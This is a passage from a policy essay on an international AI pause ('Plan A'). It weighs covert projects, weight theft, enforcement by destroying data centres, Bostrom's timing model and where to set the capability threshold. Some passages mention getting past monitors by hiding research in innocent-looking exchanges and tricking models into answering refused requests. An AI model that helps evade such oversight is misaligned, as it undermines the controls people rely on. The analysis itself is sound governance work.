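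A theft could remove most of the delay. A project that stole the weights of a top-expert model would only have to do the work that takes a leading company two months. With a thirtieth of the compute, this would take about 11 months by Gan's rule and 22 by the authors' rule, both shorter than the 24 months assumed for detection and response. Even without a theft, the project might avoid part of the delay by training its own model on the permitted model's answers.

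A far more efficient method would make the shortage of chips matter less. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* points out that, by one estimate, running a human brain takes about one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) a second, which is roughly what an H100 can do. If someone discovered a sufficiently brain-like method, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents might run more than a million human-level minds. A co-author replied that such sudden improvements have been rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair reason to think such a discovery unlikely in any given year, but under full transparency a covert project would probably learn of it as soon as everyone else did.

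Covert projects could also use methods that governments had banned. Forethought notes that companies in Plan A may research new algorithms but must publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt the banned ones immediately.

A covert project could also get help from the permitted models if it can get past the monitors. One reader points out that the authors accept in their own transparency plan that someone could hide research inside innocent-looking exchanges. The reader also notes that people can often trick models into answering requests they are trained to refuse. If a project managed this, it could use models in legal data centres for much of its thinking and save its own chips for experiments.

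Finally, the plan might start too late. A co-author says in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that covert projects are much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI has automated coding. In the scenario, the agreement begins a year before that. Kokotajlo's median forecast in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, an agreement in 2029 would begin too late for the authors' reassuring estimates to apply.

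### If a government breaks the agreement openly

Plan A's data centres create a faster route to superintelligence than any covert project has. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calculates from Plan A's rule that this growth would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. The true times might be longer, since some experiments take a while however many chips are available, but a response that took months would clearly be too late.

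The threat to destroy the data centres is meant to prevent this. Forethought doubts that the other side could detect a violation and destroy the chips within days. The violator might tamper with the monitoring equipment, disable the remote shutdown and send troops to defend the site. It might also copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing the chips. The arrangement gets even harder with more than two powers. If European data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

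A government might also decide not to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American chips, the United States would destroy China's in return. The new factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, or the violator could quickly rebuild, so both countries would lose most of their economies. China would also fall further behind. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive. China's leaders would therefore carry out the threat only if they feared uncontrolled AI more than economic ruin and a weaker position against the United States.

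They might also be unsure whether the United States had cheated at all. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show incoming missiles. An AI breakout might give no such signal, and experts might disagree about whether it was happening. The critique adds that either country could use its power over the other's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

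Forethought suggests giving highly reliable AI systems the authority to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would shorten the response time and make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies.

The other option is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. An open violator would then have much less computing power, but a covert project would benefit more from leaks. Forethought leans towards starting this way, because governments can add data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the co-author Thomas Larsen thinks the new data centres are worth building only if faster progress has large benefits, monitoring is reliable and the threat of destruction works.

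### Whether anyone could hold AI at expert level

Some critics think the pause would fail even if every government obeyed it. One argues that nobody could keep control of a million AIs as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, however strict the regulation. The same critic doubts that AI could stay near this level for years without somebody building superintelligence.

A co-author replied that the plan assumes control will work up to about top-expert level. If it doesn't, the pause must come at a lower level where control does work. The critic thinks that level is below the first reasoning models, which would rule out the strongest models already in use. The authors have not shown that control would hold for years against millions of such systems. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

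The ceiling could also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Another reader imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset that made its model smoother to use. Academics sense that the model has also become more capable, but the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints, and by the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The reader doubts that such regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two, and has more confidence in governments' ability to control chips and factories.

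Plan A includes no procedure for settling these disputes. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the scenario bans a practice if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Kokotajlo replied that even a loose arrangement, with nations handling cases as they arose, would be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but slow decisions are especially risky at a threshold this high, because a small rise in the ceiling could close much of the remaining gap to superintelligence.

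### If the agreement collapses

The authors consider the collapse of the agreement a greater risk than a covert project. One co-author puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years at about 50%, compared with about 20% for a covert project that overtakes the deal or forces its end. They think a collapse would turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, but not by enough to offset how much more likely it is.

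If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years would mean about a one-in-three chance that the agreement failed between 2029 and 2035, before the pause at top-expert level had begun. The later it failed, the less time would be left. At top-expert level, the leading companies would already have the models that a covert project would need to steal, and any chips that survived would let them advance very quickly. After a pause at a lower level, governments would have more time to negotiate a new agreement.

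The authors conclude from the same risk that an agreement unlikely to last should instead produce as much safety research as possible before it ends. They accept that a lower pause, which they call Plan S, is preferable for anyone who expects the deal to be stable and doubts that stronger AI would help much with safety or could be built without greater risk.

### When a high threshold leaves enough time

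A threshold at top-expert level can leave enough time to catch a covert project that has few chips and no access to the permitted models. Even if 38% of all progress leaked, a project in the example above would need at least 24 months if it had less than about a fourteenth of a leading developer's compute. The paper's estimate is a thirtieth. The agreement would also have to begin before AI had automated much of AI research, and no one could be allowed to discover a method that made a few chips sufficient.

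If the project stole a top-expert model, it would stay 24 months from superintelligence only if its compute were below 1/144 of the leading developer's by Gan's rule, or 1/35 by the paper's rule. If the stolen model could help someone release a pathogen, there would be no margin. Against a government that seized its own data centres, the threshold would be safe only if others could detect the violation and destroy the chips within days.

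A government that could not rule out theft would have to set the threshold low enough to leave time for detection and response even if a violator started from a stolen model. In the same example, with a thirtieth of the compute and 24 months for detection and response, that threshold is about halfway between automated engineering and top-expert level.

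## The costs of setting the threshold lower

A threshold halfway to top-expert level, or lower, would leave more time to catch a violator. But people would wait longer for the benefits of stronger AI, and safety researchers would have weaker systems to work with. Governments might also find a lower threshold harder to agree on and to keep.

### Benefits that arrive later

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and slowing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs this benefit against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

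The simplest version of the calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of dying will stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If p is the chance that everyone dies instead, building it now lengthens the average life when

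(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. But waiting for safer methods can do much better than building it now. In the fuller model, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, while safety research reduces the initial risk p₀ at a rate r. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best wait is then 9.4 years, which raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. The risk at launch is still about 19%, but another year of research would lower it only to about 17%, and about 2.5% of people would die during that year.

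The best time to launch depends on the assumptions. With an initial risk of 5% and the same rate of safety progress, it is best to launch immediately. The best time also depends on a person's age and health, since the old and the sick lose most from a delay, while the young have more time to wait for a safer launch.

The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now. In a comment under the forum version, Bostrom declines to defend this as the correct moral view. One reader objects that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality.

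Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would wait much longer, because only the risk of extinction from other causes would count against waiting. If that risk were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the best wait in the 50% example would be about 38 years. Even on this view, accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, as Binder (2021) finds in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

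Bostrom's calculation estimates what people lose if superintelligence is delayed. Nobody has superintelligence during a pause, whether the threshold is at today's level or at top-expert level, so a lower threshold deprives people of those very long lives only if it makes the wait for superintelligence longer. During the pause, they do lose the benefits of AIs between those two levels. But even AI frozen at today's capabilities would bring changes on the scale of the internet over 20 years, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

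The largest loss may be in medicine. Bostrom points out that better treatments for ageing would make people much less likely to die during a long pause. If the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years does now. AI near top-expert level might find such treatments. Governments with a lower threshold could try to get some of this benefit by exempting specialised medical AI, but inspectors would have to check that nobody used it to design pathogens.

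### Safety research on weaker systems

Bostrom would rather pause late than early, because he expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test and use it. In one scenario, research reduces the risk by 10% a year before that point, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, and then by 25% over the next year. A 16-month pause once the system exists would therefore cut the remaining risk by 48%, compared with 13% for the same pause earlier.

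If developers could also choose when to build the system, they might do best to build it quickly. In this scenario, if the system were five years away and the initial risk were 50%, the best plan would be to build it at once and wait about four years before deploying it.

But these rates are assumptions, and such a system would already be at the danger level. The model also has a single decision-maker, so nobody steals the system or builds another one during the pause. Bostrom does consider a doubling of the yearly death rate once the system exists, which cuts the best pause in one case from 4.1 years to 1.3. Rogue actors could cause such a rise, and pausing at a lower capability level would leave them a less capable system to steal.

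One co-author of *Plan A* also worries that a pause at a low level could waste much of its time. Making superintelligence safe may take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, which large numbers of capable AIs could do far sooner. Research on one kind of AI may also not apply to the next. Most safety research from a long pause before the invention of the transformer, for example, would have been useless for today's models. The co-author gives these personal estimates:

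| What happens | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A well-run ten-year slowdown that follows *Plan A* | 95% |
| A ten-year slowdown through strict compute caps, with no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The estimates do not show how much would be lost by setting the threshold lower, because a uniform compute cap differs from *Plan A* in more than the level of AI it permits. The 50% estimate is based on the assumption that regulators cannot tell safety research from other research, so a low threshold with exemptions for safety research might do considerably better.

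The 95% figure also depends on *Plan A* going well for ten years. But *Plan A*'s co-authors have estimated a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or degrades significantly in that time, and a 20% chance that a covert project defeats it. If these risks were independent, and either failure left the world as badly off as no slowdown, the chance of a great future under *Plan A* would fall to 50%. A uniform cap would match that only if it were certain to hold.

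Others think an early pause has little downside, because humans may have to do most of the safety research anyway. AI can learn to improve AI by trial and error, since a test score shows whether a change worked. It is much harder to check whether an AI is trustworthy, so researchers might not be able to rely on AI for safety research. In that case, stronger AI would speed up progress toward dangerous capabilities much more than it would speed up safety research.

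The comparison with the years before the transformer is also weaker now. If AI were paused at its late-2026 level, researchers would have models that already speed up research at a leading company. Much of what they learn should carry over to the next generation if it works similarly. A higher threshold is most useful if AI's ability to help with safety grows faster than its ability to do harm, but nobody has measured this well.

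### Chips that pile up during a pause

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can develop AI faster when it ends. In Gan's scenario, a leading developer with a fixed stock of chips would need about 32 months to get from automated engineering to top-expert level. If its chips doubled every six months during a three-year pause, it would have 64 times as many at the end. By Gan's square-root rule, it would then need only four months, compared with 18 months if there had been no pause.

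More developers could also join the race. Forethought points out that during the pause, more companies and countries would gain enough chips and know-how for a very fast intelligence explosion.

This is a stronger argument against long pauses with unlimited chips than against low thresholds. Suppose the pause in the example collapses after three years. On a scale where 0 is automated engineering and 1 is top-expert level, the leading developer would reach top-expert level in about eight days if the threshold were 0.8, and in a month if it were 0.5.

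A lower threshold therefore leaves more time after a collapse, unless it also makes the pause longer. If chips kept doubling every six months, an extra 23 months of pause would cancel the advantage of a threshold of 0.5 over one of 0.8. *Plan A* assumes that chips have a stronger effect, in which case 16 months would be enough.

A limit on the total number of chips removes most of the problem, but a cap on training compute does not, because companies could keep buying chips to run the models they already have. If AI is to keep improving, Forethought's alternative of banning new chips and chip factories would cause more progress to leak to covert projects and leave developers with less compute for safer but less efficient designs.

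Both drawbacks matter less when the aim is to hold AI at a fixed level, because the permitted models do not have to improve. The ban would still leave less computing power for ordinary users and safety research. It also would not stop researchers from finding better methods, which developers could use if the ban collapsed.

A low threshold might slow chip purchases even without a ban. One reader of Forethought's essay notes that language models finance much of the current expansion. If companies could not sell better models, investors might put less money into data centres. But demand for the existing models could keep growing for years.

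### A line that is harder to agree on

Many people would accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, and lawmakers could put that principle into law without making anyone give anything up if they set the threshold above current models. Setting it below current models would require an immediate sacrifice to prevent a danger that most people have never seen.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. If the public will accept only one pause, it is better to save it until the dangerous system exists, given the rates of safety progress Bostrom assumes. Governments might also exempt military projects to win support for a low threshold. Bostrom fears that this would move AI development into the armed forces, where outsiders could see less of it. The exemption would also give a rogue state a legal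 place to hide a covert project.

A pause could also last too long. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced international ban is particularly at risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. Even leaders who want to resume development might keep putting it off.

These risks are plausible, but there has been no comparable pause to test them against. Waiting also makes a pause politically harder, because people come to rely on each new model. A crisis might create the will for a pause later, but by then open-weight models might be too capable for any threshold to work.

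A freeze at the current frontier is the lowest threshold that takes nothing away from anyone. Governments that consider it slightly too high might still choose it and get the rest of the safety margin from tighter limits on chips. That would work only if they could find most of the chips that a covert project might use.

### Which mistake is worse

A threshold that is too low deprives people of some benefits of AI every year, but governments can raise it, whereas a single failure under a threshold that is too high may be impossible to undo. This is a reason to choose a lower threshold when nobody knows exactly where the safe one is.

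Bostrom's simple model shows how much extra delay a safer launch could justify. Suppose launching superintelligence after a pause at the higher threshold carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Pausing at a lower threshold makes the launch safer but delays it. The table shows how far the risk must fall for the delay to be worthwhile, counting only people alive now.

| Extra delay | Risk must fall from 20% to below |
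|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% |
| 2 years | 16% |
| 5 years | 10% |
| 10 years | Not worthwhile even if the risk falls to zero |

Even by this measure, a lower threshold that adds two years of delay is worthwhile if it prevents a fifth of the risk. Someone who also values future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction. But the calculation assumes that the delay ends, and a pause that became permanent would be far worse than the table shows.

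Governments might also not notice that they had set the threshold too low, because a correctly set threshold would prevent a catastrophe too. They could set review dates and agree in advance what evidence would justify raising it. Safety tests would help, but perhaps not enough. The tests in one of Bostrom's models can identify clearly terrible systems, but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

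The case for a low threshold also depends on how dangerous AI is compared with other threats. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk of an existential catastrophe if AI accounts for a large share of that risk. If engineered pandemics or nuclear war were the greater danger, and stronger AI could help prevent them, a low threshold could make people less safe. The case is also weaker if failing to catch a rogue actor would give it only a temporary lead that others could recover from.

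The asymmetry is weaker still if a long pause collapses, because governments may then be unable to correct their mistake. They might not get a second pause, and developers would race with all the chips and methods that had accumulated. Suppose a lower threshold cuts a covert project's chance of success from 20% to 5%, but lengthens the pause from five years to ten. If the agreement has a 50% chance of lasting ten years, and the risk of collapse is the same each year, the chance that it collapses before the pause ends rises from 29% to 50%. The lower threshold is the better choice only if a collapse is less than about 70% as bad as a successful covert project.

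The harm from a collapse of the pause would depend partly on how many chips there were by then. If the number of chips had stayed fixed, the leading developer in the earlier example would need almost eight months to get from 0.5 to top-expert level. It would need only one month if the number had grown without restriction for three years. The extra seven months or so might give governments a chance to negotiate again.
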